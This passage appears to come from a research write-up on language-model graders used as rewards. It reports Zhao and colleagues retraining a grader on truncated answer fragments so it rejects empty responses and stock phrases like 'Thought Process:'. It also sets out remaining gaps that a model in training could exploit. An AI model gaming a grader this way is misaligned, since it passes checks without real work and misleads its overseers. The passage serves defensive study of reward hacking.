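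The main obstacle is the cost of collecting human reasons. When the team rewarded the grader's reasons only on examples that had human reasons, and rewarded only outcomes on the rest, the grader did worse than when it was trained on outcomes alone. The team succeeded by training another model to predict the reasons score and updating it as the grader changed. Without the updates, its predictions gradually became less accurate because the grader's critiques no longer resembled the ones the model had been trained on.

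### Retraining graders on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues used far fewer resources to fix the fault that leads graders to accept "Thought Process:" as a correct answer. They started with the 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had used to train the specialised grader Multi-sub RM. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution and kept only the first sentence. A typical one states only that the solution needs the mode, median and average of some donations. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as failures and trained Qwen2.5-7B on these and the original 160,000 answers.

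| Grader | Empty responses passed, average | Worst case | Kappa with human labels | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 89.1% |
| Trained on the 160,000 answers (Multi-sub RM) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 95.0% |
| Trained on these plus the 20,000 fragments | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 94.5% |

After training, the grader accepted almost no empty responses, and its accuracy on real answers hardly changed. A 32-billion-parameter version accepted 0.8% of them on average. None of the ten test phrases appeared among the training fragments, so the grader had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases.

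Most of the drop in the average came from the ordinary training on 160,000 answers rather than from the fragments, although Qwen2.5-7B also had a different prompt. The labels for that training came from Qwen2.5-72B, which passes two thirds of empty responses. This weakness evidently didn't carry over, probably because nearly all the labelled answers were real attempts. The fragments mainly helped with the worst remaining cases.

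Zhao and colleagues did not report training another model with the repaired grader. The ten test phrases are fixed, but a model in training keeps trying new answers and gets rewarded for any that pass. The fragments don't cover phrases near the end of an answer, such as those that signal reflection or self-checking, and the researchers suggest looking at these.

The repair also doesn't help graders catch bad arguments in full-length answers. The fragments stop before a conclusion, so a grader can reject them just because they have no final answer. For the other 160,000 answers, the grader's task was to decide whether the final answer matched the reference, so more training of this kind would make it pass the faulty X-ray argument more reliably.

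One could extend the method by training on the kind of pairs described earlier for testing graders, labelling the sound answers as passes and the versions with one broken inference as failures. Zhao and colleagues didn't try this, and it would take more work than cutting answers off after the first sentence, because an expert would have to check each pair.
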